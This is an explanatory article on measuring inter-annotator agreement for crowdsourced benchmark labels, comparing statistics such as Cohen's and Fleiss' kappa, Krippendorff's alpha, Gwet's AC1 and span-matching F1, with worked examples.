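# Inter-Annotator Agreement for Crowdsourced Benchmark Labels, and How Strict Matching Understates It

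## What is compared when crowd labels are checked for agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who label the same material independently give it the same labels. Researchers who build machine learning datasets report it as evidence that their labels are reliable. It matters for benchmarks, which are test sets with reference answers that developers use to score AI systems. A system earns a point when its output matches the reference answer, so a good system can miss a point it deserved if the reference answer is arbitrary.

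Many reference answers come from crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers seldom meet these workers and may have given them little or no training, so they want some sign that a label reflects the item and not just the worker who labeled it. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Of those with human annotators, 52% reported at least one agreement figure. These figures are hard to compare because researchers use the word "agreement" for several different comparisons.

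### From an item to a reference answer

An item is one thing to label, such as a sentence, an image or a question. Researchers can have a single worker label each item, but for test sets they often collect redundant labels, which several workers give independently to the same item. Consolidation then turns the redundant labels into one consolidated annotation, which the benchmark uses as its reference answer. Many papers call this step aggregation or adjudication and call the result a gold label. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes a usage that distinguishes gold labels, which often come from experts, from "silver labels", which come from a majority vote among ordinary annotators.

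Each item in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus is a pair of sentences, labeled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed a worker a photo caption and asked for a new sentence to fit each of the three labels. For about 57,000 of the resulting pairs, four more workers then chose a label, giving each pair five labels including the original writer's. A label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label. One pair consists of "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and a sentence about a happy woman in a fairy costume. It received three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction, so its gold label was neutral.

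No label reached three votes on about 2% of the pairs. Bowman and colleagues kept these pairs in the corpus with a dash in place of a label, but left them out of training and evaluation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes a later corpus labeled with the same five-vote procedure. In both corpora, consolidating the votes therefore also keeps the pairs that workers disagreed on most from affecting a system's score.

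Voting suits a short list of fixed labels, while numerical ratings are usually averaged. WordSim-353, a benchmark of word similarity, contains 353 word pairs, each rated by 13 workers on a ten-point scale, and researchers who test systems on it use only the mean rating. When workers write labels in their own words, the labels may all differ, leaving no majority. In *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (Roit, Klein and colleagues, 2019), two workers independently wrote questions about a verb and marked the answers in the sentence. A third worker then combined the two sets by checking the questions, merging or correcting the answers, and removing duplicates.

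Nobody can say exactly how common each method is, because dataset papers often do not report it. Among the datasets to which such a step applied, Klie and colleagues found majority voting in 34% and manual curation by skilled annotators in 14%. Only two used a statistical model that weights workers by their estimated accuracy. For 46%, the publication described the method unclearly or not at all, so readers cannot tell whether the agreement figure describes the labels that the benchmark uses.

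### Three comparisons under one name

Worker-vs-worker agreement compares the annotations of two individual workers on the same items. With more than two workers, researchers usually average over the pairs. The result indicates how likely a second worker with the same instructions is to give the same label as the first. It therefore reflects the labelling process, namely how clear the instructions are, how hard the items are and how carefully people work. Bowman and colleagues report a similar figure, finding that an individual worker's label matched the sentence author's label 85.8% of the time. This is not quite worker-vs-worker agreement, because the author had written a sentence to fit a given label, while the other workers judged a finished pair.

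Researchers also compare a worker's labels with the consolidated annotation. This shows how well the reference answer represents the individual workers behind it, or how far one worker strays from the group. In the Stanford corpus, individual labels matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, slightly more often than they matched the author's label. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the worker's own vote helps decide the gold label. A label needs three of five votes to win, so on any pair with a gold label, at least three of the five labels must match it, even if all five workers guessed.

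When a worker's labels are compared with the majority label, the worker's own vote can only raise the agreement, so a low result is stronger evidence of disagreement. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label on the items that annotator had labelled. They used kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. The majority label looked like any other reference answer, but it poorly represented the judgement of a third of the people who had produced it.

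The obvious fix is to remove the worker's vote from the reference. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, exclude each annotator in turn and compare that person with the rest. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, did much the same with three computer-science students, who were not crowd workers. The students had labelled 156 scenarios by whether an AI agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Each held-out student agreed with the other two on between 73.8% and 79.8% of scenarios. In a group this small, the two remaining annotators may disagree, leaving no majority to compare with. The reduced reference also always rests on fewer votes than the one in the benchmark.

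Consolidated agreement compares two consolidated annotations of the same items, each made by a separate group of workers. It measures whether the benchmark would end up with the same reference answers if the researchers repeated their whole procedure with new people. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that this is the right measure for a dataset whose users see only consolidated annotations. Users of WordSim-353, for example, don't use single ratings, so the reliability of a single rating doesn't describe the data they work with. Consolidated agreement is usually higher than worker-vs-worker agreement because combining labels cancels some individual errors. Wong and Paritosh ask researchers to report both, worker-vs-worker agreement for the labelling process and consolidated agreement for the data.

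Measuring agreement between consolidated labels directly requires labelling every item at least twice, with a full group of workers each time. Splitting the existing workers into groups is cheaper. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) divided its crowd into two groups, consolidated each group's labels separately and compared the two results as if they came from two experts. Each half is smaller than the full group, so the labels being compared are somewhat weaker than the consolidated labels in the dataset.

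The measured agreement also depends on how each group's labels are combined. *PO-EMO* (2020), a study of the emotions that poems evoke, had ten crowd annotators label each of 59 stanzas. It drew two sets of five from the ten, a thousand times over, and varied how many votes an emotion needed to count as a set's choice. For most emotions, the two sets agreed best when the threshold was two or three votes out of five.

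Repeating only the last step of consolidation is a weaker test. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had adjudicators decide whether passages in chatbot answers to medical questions contained factual errors. Researchers often make such a final decision only once, but here two adjudicators judged each passage in a subset. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of their passages and pairs of fact-checkers on 67%. Both members of a pair had read comments from the same earlier annotation, so the figures show how stable the final decision is when its input stays the same. Earlier judgements had already differed on most of the passages, and easier material would probably have produced more agreement.

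### Reliability and validity

All of these comparisons concern reliability, which is whether labelling again would give the same labels, rather than validity, which is whether the labels are right. Harvey and colleagues warn against treating reliability as validity, because annotators can agree while all misinterpreting the concept in the same way. For instance, if the instructions never mention dates, every worker may leave them out, and so will a second group given the same instructions. Klie and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity.

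### The unit, the matching rule and the statistic

Any agreement figure depends on three choices. One is whether to compare individual workers' annotations or consolidated ones, which can change the figure even when every label stays the same. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models generally agreed more closely with the majority vote of three human coders than with the individual coders, though the texts, instructions and models' labels were the same in both comparisons.

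Researchers also choose the matching rule, which determines whether two labels count as the same. Even with fixed categories, they must decide how fine the categories are. Pochampally's three students reached an alpha (another score corrected for chance) of 0.437 on the four possible responses. The same labels gave 0.543 when the only distinction was between acting and everything else, so the students agreed more on whether the agent should hold back than on why. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026), an audit of tests in which a system searches for images, reports that nine annotators likewise agreed less often on the exact set of problems with a query than on whether the query was valid. When workers write text or mark passages, researchers have much more to decide, including how far two marked passages must overlap to match.

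The statistic then turns the matches and mismatches into one number. It may be a plain percentage, a chance-corrected score such as kappa or alpha, or F1, which suits lists of varying length. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) bases the choice on the kind of label, the number of annotators and whether some labels are missing. The choice matters more in some studies than in others. In the image-search audit, kappa and alpha led to the same conclusion. In Cecil and Freedman's study, however, the medical experts agreed on 81% of passages but had an alpha of only 0.05, because nearly all their labels were "error" and chance alone would have produced most of the matches.

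### One sentence and two workers

An invented example illustrates the matching rule. It uses the format of QA-SRL (question-answer driven semantic role labelling), the task that Roit and colleagues gave their workers. For a chosen verb, a worker writes a question about each participant or circumstance of the event and marks the words in the sentence that answer it. In this example, two workers independently label the verb "approved" in the sentence "The council approved the plan in March".

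| What the question asks for | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the approving | "Who approved something?" (the council) | "Who approved something?" (the council) |
| The thing approved | "What was approved?" (the plan) | "What did someone approve?" (plan) |
| The time | "When was something approved?" (in March) | no question |

The only substantive difference between the workers is that Worker 2 left out the time, which the sentence states. Any sensible measure should count this omission against their agreement.

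In the middle row, Worker 1 wrote the question in the passive voice and Worker 2 wrote it in the active, but both ask what the council approved. Their marked answers differ only by the word "the" and refer to the same plan. A computer that compares the entries character by character finds that neither the questions nor the answers match.

A false rejection occurs when a matching rule counts equivalent labels like these as different. Loosening the rule risks false acceptances, where labels with different meanings count as the same. For example, a rule that compared only the answers would match "Who approved something?" with "Who might have approved something?" whenever both workers had marked "the council", although the first question is about an actual approval and the second is about a possible one.

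## Agreement on fixed categories

When workers choose from a fixed list of categories, the matching rule is usually simple: two labels match if they are the same category. How good the agreement looks then depends mostly on the statistic. The plainest one is percentage agreement, also called raw or observed agreement:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{items on which the two labels match}}{\text{all items}}$$

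Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. Suppose two workers answer yes-or-no questions without reading them, and each says "yes" at random 90% of the time. They will both say "yes" on about 81% of the items and both say "no" on about 1%, so they will agree on about 82% even though their labels carry no information about the items.

Chance correction rescales the score so that luck alone gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1:

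$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and the fraction is the share of it that the workers achieved. A negative score means they agreed less often than chance predicts. Nobody can observe how often workers guess, so every such statistic needs an assumption about $P_e$, and the common ones differ mainly in that assumption.

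### How each statistic estimates chance

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is for two workers who label the same items. It gives each worker their own rate of using each category. If Worker 1 gives category $c$ to a share $p_{1c}$ of the items and Worker 2 gives it to a share $p_{2c}$, then

$$P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

This suits two annotators who stay for the whole project, but it works less well for a crowd. Ann and Ben may label one item and Carla and Dev the next, so the "Worker 1" column in the spreadsheet combines labels from different people.

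Fleiss' kappa handles any number of workers, and different people may label different items, but every item needs the same number of labels. Let $n$ be the number of items, $r$ the number of labels per item, and $r_{ic}$ the number of workers who gave item $i$ the category $c$. Then

$$P_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_c \frac{r_{ic}(r_{ic}-1)}{r(r-1)}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c \pi_c^2$$

The observed part is the share of worker pairs whose labels match, averaged over items. An item labelled yes, yes and no has three pairs, of which one matches, so it scores one third. In the chance part, $\pi_c$ is the share of all labels that fall in category $c$. With two workers, Fleiss' kappa is the same as an older statistic, Scott's pi. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that Scott's pi assumes the two workers use any given category at the same rate, while Cohen's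 kappa lets their rates differ.

Krippendorff's alpha also works when some labels are missing. It counts disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For unordered categories, $D_o$ is the share of mismatches among pairs of labels on the same item, with each item weighted by its number of labels. $D_e$ is the share of mismatches among pairs drawn from all the labels, regardless of item. Items with a single label form no pairs and are excluded, but the remaining items can have different numbers of labels. Alpha can also treat some mismatches as worse than others, which matters more for labels that workers write or mark themselves. When two annotators have labelled everything, alpha matches Scott's pi apart from a small adjustment for sample size, because it pools the two workers' labels. James incorrectly equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this case.

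The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for data in which one category dominates. With $K$ categories, its chance term is

$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_c \pi_c(1-\pi_c)$$

With two categories, the chance term in AC1 equals $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of labels in one category. This is the probability that two labels drawn at random *differ*. It is largest when workers use both categories equally often. As one category takes over, it shrinks towards zero, while the chance term in kappa rises towards 1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that the chance term in AC1 can never exceed 0.5.

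### Two tables with 85% raw agreement

In this invented example, two pairs of workers each label 100 items "yes" or "no", and each pair agrees on 85. One pair sees mostly "yes" items, while the other sees a balanced set.

| | Mostly yes | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both workers choose yes | 80 | 42 |
| Both workers choose no | 5 | 43 |
| Only Worker 1 chooses yes | 10 | 8 |
| Only Worker 2 chooses yes | 5 | 7 |
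| Percentage agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

In the mostly-yes set, Worker 1 chooses "yes" 90 times and Worker 2 chooses it 85 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. In the balanced set, the workers choose "yes" 50 and 49 times, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Each pair disagrees on 15 items, but chance alone would produce only 22 disagreements in the mostly-yes set, compared with 50 in the balanced one.

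The difference in kappa reflects a real difference in how well the workers agreed on "no". In the mostly-yes set, they gave 25 "no" labels in total, and only 10 of those were on items that both workers labeled "no". In the balanced set, they gave 101, and 86 matched. The workers in the mostly-yes set agreed well on "yes", which is easy when nearly every item is "yes", but poorly on which items were exceptions. If the benchmark is meant to test whether a system can find the exceptions, 85% agreement overstates how reliable the labels are.

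But kappa is also unstable in a skewed set, because it depends heavily on a few items. If three of the five joint "no" items became joint "yes" items, raw agreement would stay at 0.85 and kappa would drop to 0.13. Statisticians call low kappa beside high raw agreement the kappa paradox, or the prevalence effect. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) examines it along with a second paradox, in which Cohen's kappa rises when the two workers use the categories at more different rates. In the mostly-yes set, if all 15 disagreements were items that only Worker 1 called "yes", the workers' rates of "yes" would differ more, yet kappa would rise from 0.32 to 0.35.

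Kappa also cannot reach 1 when two workers choose "yes" at different rates. In the mostly-yes set, the workers choose "yes" 90 and 85 times out of 100 items, so they can match on at most 95 items and kappa cannot exceed 0.77. According to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), Cohen recommended dividing kappa by this maximum before describing its strength in words, and researchers have largely forgotten the advice. Dividing by 0.77 here gives 0.41.

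AC1 avoids the low score, but it can also be high when workers don't read the items. The two workers who said "yes" 90% of the time without reading would get a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78, which most readers would take for good work. So AC1 is a poor replacement for kappa when the concern is careless work. It is more useful reported alongside kappa, since a large gap between the two indicates that the categories are skewed.

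### The same effect in 2026 benchmarks

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, studied whether translated test questions can stand in for questions written in the local language. Three professional annotators per language, all native speakers, marked 100 local questions as culturally sensitive or not. The Danish and Swedish results are close to a real version of the invented tables:

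| Language | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Swedish | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Norwegian | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The Danish questions came from citizenship and residence tests, and 277 of the 300 Danish labels were "sensitive". The Swedish questions were more mixed. Kappa is even lower for the Danish annotators than for the Norwegian ones, who agreed with each other much less often.

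Thellmann and colleagues attribute the low Danish kappa to prevalence, and the arithmetic supports this. However, the AC1 of 0.88 should not be taken as the true score, because three annotators who assigned "sensitive" at random, at the Danish rate, would be expected to reach an AC1 of about 0.84. The published counts also imply that all three annotators chose "not sensitive" on just two questions, while only one chose it on fifteen others. The annotators considered nearly every question in the Danish sample sensitive, so the sample contains too few exceptions to show whether they could recognise a question that is not.

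The rare category is easier to assess in a larger sample. In *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators reviewed 3,360 attempts by AI models to control a simulated robot. They agreed unanimously on whether the model had located the right object in 97.4% of attempts, with a kappa of 0.72 and an AC1 of 0.98. They agreed unanimously on whether it had planned its movements sensibly in 97.1% of attempts, with a kappa of 0.96. The majority answer was "yes" for 97% of attempts on the first question and 57% on the second.

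Zhang and colleagues conclude that kappa understates agreement when answers are this lopsided. Their conclusion is fair for the typical attempt but too generous for the failures. The published figures imply that at least one annotator saw a failure to locate the object in roughly 160 attempts, and that all three saw it in fewer than half of those. A skewed category also doesn't always lower kappa. The majority said the model understood what its commands did in 98.8% of attempts, but kappa was still 0.97 because the annotators almost never disagreed about the exceptions.

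Kappa can be negative in small samples even when most ratings match. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports ratings of 28 extracted issues on a short numbered scale. For the form of the summaries, the two ratings were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than one point apart, yet weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was −0.11. These figures could arise from 22 issues with two top scores and six with one top score and one score a point lower, where the first rating was the lower one on four issues and the second on two. No issue would then have received the lower score twice, so the ratings would have matched slightly less often than expected by chance. For another measure in the same study, a count that varied widely between issues, weighted kappa was 0.91 or 0.85, depending on the weights.

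Reporting observed and chance agreement alongside kappa lets readers see whether a jump in kappa comes from annotators agreeing more or from the formula's correction for chance. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a large collection of labelled web pages, reports all three values.

### Merging categories

A list of categories may draw distinctions that the researchers don't need. Suppose they only want to know whether a text is hostile, but workers can choose "angry" or "annoyed". If two workers choose differently between these labels, strict matching falsely rejects the pair, and merging the two categories fixes the error. Merging cannot lower raw agreement, because every existing match remains and mismatches between the merged categories become matches. Kappa can rise or fall, since merging also makes chance matches more likely.

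*Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) proves that with three or more categories, there is normally at least one pair of categories whose merger raises kappa and at least one whose merger lowers it. The paper's example uses data from Cohen's original article, in which each parent in 200 couples chose one of three personality types for their oldest child. The table gives the percentage of couples with each combination of answers.

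| Father's choice | Mother: type 1 | Mother: type 2 | Mother: type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 44 | 5 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 7 | 20 | 3 |
| Type 3 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

The parents agreed on 70% of the children, and kappa was 0.49. Each possible merger raises raw agreement, but the one that raises it most is the one that lowers kappa:

| Types merged | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
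| None | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Whether merging two types raises or lowers kappa depends on how often the parents mixed them up, divided by how often chance alone would have. This ratio is 0.12 / 0.33 = 0.36 for types 1 and 2, 0.59 for types 1 and 3, and 0.89 for types 2 and 3. For the whole table, it is total disagreement divided by expected disagreement, 0.30 / 0.59 = 0.51, which is 1 minus kappa. A merger raises kappa when the pair's ratio is above the overall ratio and lowers it when the pair's ratio is below. Types 1 and 2 account for more disagreements than any other pair, but because both are common, chance would have produced nearly three times as many.

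The proof follows from this rule. The overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for the separate pairs, so unless those ratios are all equal, some lie above the average and some below. Warrens states the theorem for any nontrivial table, which is slightly too broad because in some tables no merger changes kappa. *On Agreement Tables with Constant Kappa Values* deals with these exceptions.

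When two categories are equivalent, workers choose between them more or less arbitrarily and mix them up at least as often as chance predicts. The ratio for that pair is then at least 1, which is above the overall ratio whenever kappa is positive, so by the rule, merging them raises kappa. A fall in kappa therefore suggests that workers were telling the categories apart. A rise is weaker evidence that the categories are equivalent, because workers may also confuse categories that differ in meaning. Warrens warns that a merged scale can be more reliable but no longer make sense as a set of categories.

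With three or more workers, the result can also depend on what counts as agreement. *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) extends the theorem to this case, using 118 tissue slides that three pathologists had sorted into five diagnoses. One merger of diagnoses lowered the kappa based on pairs of pathologists from 0.468 to 0.440 but raised the kappa based on unanimous verdicts from 0.432 to 0.441.

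Raw agreement can rise substantially while kappa rises only slightly. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents act on information from sources that should not decide the matter, such as an outdated record. Three outside annotators gave each of 2,400 items one of four labels: valid, invalid, neutral or excluded. Merging the three labels other than "invalid" raised raw agreement from 0.671 to 0.854, but Fleiss' kappa rose only from 0.608 to 0.626.

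The agreement figures here are the share of items on which all three annotators chose the same label, whereas Fleiss' kappa is based on agreement between pairs of annotators. Pairwise agreement, converted from these figures, rose from 0.78 to about 0.90. The reported kappas imply that chance agreement also rose, from about 0.44 to 0.74, because only about 15% of the labels were "invalid" and the merged category covered nearly everything else. Observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance therefore both fell by a little over half. In BFCLAudit, one of the three sets of tasks, kappa fell from 0.681 to 0.646 even though unanimous agreement rose from 0.718 to 0.863. The merged labels (valid, neutral and excluded) have different meanings, so the theory gives no reason to expect kappa to improve.

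### Verbal bands

Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary but thought the scale would be a useful guide. Others have drawn up their own scales, and a common variant calls the top two bands "good" and "very good".

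The words transfer badly between tasks because kappa depends on how common each category is and how finely the list divides the items. By this scale, the Danish annotators' agreement was "fair" and the Swedish annotators' "substantial", although both groups matched on 89% of pairs. For Cohen's parents, agreement falls from "moderate" to "fair" if an analyst merges types 1 and 2, even though no parent changes an answer. James cites Wong and colleagues (2021), who argue that fixed cut-offs are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks and that researchers should compare a score with the score from a replication of the same task.

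The bands make even less sense for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that the Landis and Koch scale does not apply to AC1. Some researchers still use one cut-off for both. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of artificial joints, counts 0.80 as excellent on either statistic. Two readers who each called 95% of scans positive at random would be expected to score about 0.90 on AC1, which is above that cut-off.

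### Confidence intervals

An agreement score comes from a sample of items, and a 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty from not knowing how a different sample would have scored. For Cohen's kappa, the standard large-sample formula gives 0.06 to 0.58 in the mostly-yes set and 0.56 to 0.84 in the balanced set. With 100 items, then, agreement in the mostly-yes set could be anywhere from "slight" to "moderate". The intervals for raw agreement are much narrower, at about 0.78 to 0.92 in both sets. Halving the width of any of these intervals takes about four times as many items.

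Several software packages calculate the variance of Fleiss' kappa with a formula that assumes workers agree only by chance. The formula is valid for testing that assumption, but not for estimating the precision of a kappa well above zero. Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, finds that researchers routinely misuse it for confidence intervals, and offers a general replacement.

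The bootstrap needs no special formulas and works for every statistic in this section. From a dataset of 100 items, the analyst draws 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the labels of each drawn item together. The analyst computes the score on this sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. Thellmann and colleagues did this 5,000 times per language. For the Danish labels, they obtained intervals of −0.05 to 0.51 for kappa and 0.81 to 0.93 for AC1. The kappa interval is so wide because kappa depends heavily on the two questions that all three annotators called "not sensitive", and about 13% of the resamples would contain neither.

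A bootstrap that draws items one by one assumes that they are independent, which is often false. Liao and colleagues' annotators worked through packets of eight items that all concerned the same decision by an AI agent, so misreading that decision could affect all eight labels. For data like these, the bootstrap should draw whole packets, because drawing single items would usually make the interval too narrow. Either way, it uses the same workers' labels throughout, so the interval does not include the uncertainty from hiring different workers.

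## Agreement on labels that workers write or mark themselves

Kappa needs a list of categories and a fixed set of units to label, and many benchmark labels have neither. A worker can word a translation in practically endless ways, and two good translators rarely choose the same wording. If an analyst treats each distinct translation as its own category, almost no labels match, and kappa is close to zero however well the workers did.

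When workers mark spans (stretches of text) or draw boxes around objects, they also decide how many marks to make and where to put them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which compares people with language models on such tasks, rules out Cohen's kappa for this reason. Kappa depends on how often both workers answered "no", and here a "no" would be any span that neither marked. The manual for GATE, a text-processing toolkit, gives the example of named entities, such as people and places, in *IAA Measures for Classification Tasks*. Nobody can count the "non-entities" in a text, because nothing determines how many words a non-entity has.

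An analyst can choose what to count as an item, but kappa then depends heavily on that choice. In the earlier example, "The council approved the plan in March", Worker 1 marked "the council", "the plan" and "in March", while Worker 2 marked "the council" and "plan". The sentence has seven words, so it contains 28 possible spans. If each possible span is a yes-or-no item, kappa is 0.34. If each word is an item, kappa is 0.22. If the sentence had another 20 words that neither worker marked, the word-level kappa would rise to 0.61, even though the marks were the same. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), in which annotators marked text that could identify a person, reports the same effect. Its character-level scores are higher than its span-level scores because every unmarked character counts as agreement.

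### Pairing the marks and computing F1

Most researchers therefore ignore the joint negatives and compare only the marks that workers made. The usual procedure for two workers and one item has four steps.

1. Score each pair of marks, one from each worker, by intersection over union (IoU). For spans $A$ and $B$, this is the number of words in both divided by the number of words in either. For boxes, areas replace words.

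$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

2. Discard every pair whose IoU falls below a threshold, often 0.5.
3. Pair the marks one to one using the pairs that remain, so that as many marks as possible have a partner and none has two. Computer scientists call this maximal bipartite matching. "Bipartite" means that the marks form two groups, one per worker, and every link runs between the groups.
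4. Count the matched pairs $m$ and the marks each worker made, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and compute F1.

If Worker 1's marks serve as the reference, recall is $m/n_1$ and precision is $m/n_2$. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_1 + n_2}$$

If Worker 2 is the reference instead, precision and recall swap but F1 stays the same. F1 therefore also works for two annotators of equal standing, although it was designed to compare a system with a reference.

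The one-to-one rule stops a worker from getting credit twice for marking the same thing twice. It also matters when one worker marks a long span and the other splits it. At a threshold of $t$, each matching piece must cover at least a share $t$ of the long span, so at most $1/t$ separate pieces can match it. That allows three pieces at a threshold of 0.3, two at 0.5, and only one above 0.5.

When labels can be paired in several ways, matching the most similar pair first can lower the average similarity over all pairs. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with lists of symptoms that two annotators wrote in their own words. Pairing "fatigue" with "asthenia" first, because they are the most similar (0.90), gives an average similarity of 0.80, while the best complete pairing averages 0.84. In the paper's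 experiments, however, the two methods gave practically the same results.

### The council example

The two workers' marks for "approved" give different F1 scores under different matching rules:

| Rule for a match | Matched pairs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer spans with IoU of at least 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Identical answer spans | 1 | 0.4 |
| Answer spans with IoU of at least 0.5 and identical questions | 1 | 0.4 |

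Under the overlap rule, "the council" is a match with an IoU of 1 because both workers marked the same words. "The plan" and "plan" share one word out of two, so their IoU is 0.5, which is just enough to count as a match. Only one worker marked "in March", so it has no match. One worker made three marks and the other made two, with two matches between them, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

"The plan" and "plan" do not match under exact matching. They do match under the third rule, but the passive and active versions of the question about the plan do not. Either way, one match is lost and F1 falls to 0.4. F1 would also be 0.4 if the IoU had to be *above* 0.5 instead of *at least* 0.5, so a paper that reports F1 at "IoU 0.5" should state which it used.

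No matching rule could have scored these workers higher than 0.8, because F1 cannot exceed twice the smaller of the two workers' mark counts divided by their combined count. This limit can be low when annotators have different instructions. Prokhorov and Kalinin (2026), in *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport*, use a set of face photographs that two teams had annotated for acne. One team drew 18,983 boxes. The other team was told to mark more of the spots and drew 32,443 boxes on fewer photographs. Even if every box from the first team matched one from the second, F1 over all the boxes would be at most 0.74.

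An analyst can also drop the threshold and give each pair partial credit. Wullschleger and colleagues replace the number of matches in F1 with the sum of the pairs' similarity scores. With IoU as the similarity, the council example scores 2 × (1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.6.

### What F1 leaves out

F1 has no correction for chance. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, explain why this may matter little. Suppose both workers marked $a$ candidates, only the first marked $b$, only the second marked $c$, and neither marked $d$. Cohen's kappa is then

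$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)}$$

As $d$ grows, the terms without $d$ become negligible and $d$ cancels from the rest, leaving $2a/(2a+b+c)$, which is F1. Intuitively, two workers who choose at random from very many candidates almost never choose the same one, so there is almost no chance agreement to remove.

Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, gives an example with 227 joint positives, 31 positives from one side only and 50 from the other side only. F1 is 0.849 regardless of the number of joint negatives. Kappa is 0.675 with 192 joint negatives, and the formula above gives 0.829 with 1,992 and 0.848 with 39,992.

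The argument is weaker when workers have only a few plausible choices. A long sentence contains hundreds of possible spans, but a worker looking for who did something will probably mark a noun phrase near the verb. Two careless workers who always marked the first noun phrase would get a perfect F1 score. There is also no accepted way to estimate how often this happens. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) calls it an open problem, partly because annotators have different habits, such as marking adjacent pieces of information together or separately.

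F1 also doesn't count agreement that an item contains nothing to mark. If two workers check a text for errors and both find none, they agree completely, but the formula gives 0/0. *LLMs as Span Annotators* therefore also compares how many spans the annotators marked in each text. It uses gamma too, a chance-corrected score that aligns two sets of spans and penalises differences in position and category. Gamma can give credit for nearby spans that don't overlap, but it is undefined when either annotator has marked nothing.

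### Choosing the overlap threshold

The choice of IoU threshold can make the same marks look like excellent or mediocre agreement. *RipBench* (2026) is a benchmark for finding rip currents, the narrow flows that carry swimmers away from a beach. Two experts each re-annotated 200 images that the other had labelled, without seeing the earlier labels. Of the 600 pairs of boxes, 98.3% had an IoU above 0.5, but only 67.8% were above 0.75. Across ordinary boxes, tilted boxes and outlines, the shares ranged from 95% to 98% at the lower threshold and from 52% to 68% at the higher one. Rip currents have no sharp edges, so the experts could agree on a current's location but mark its boundary differently.

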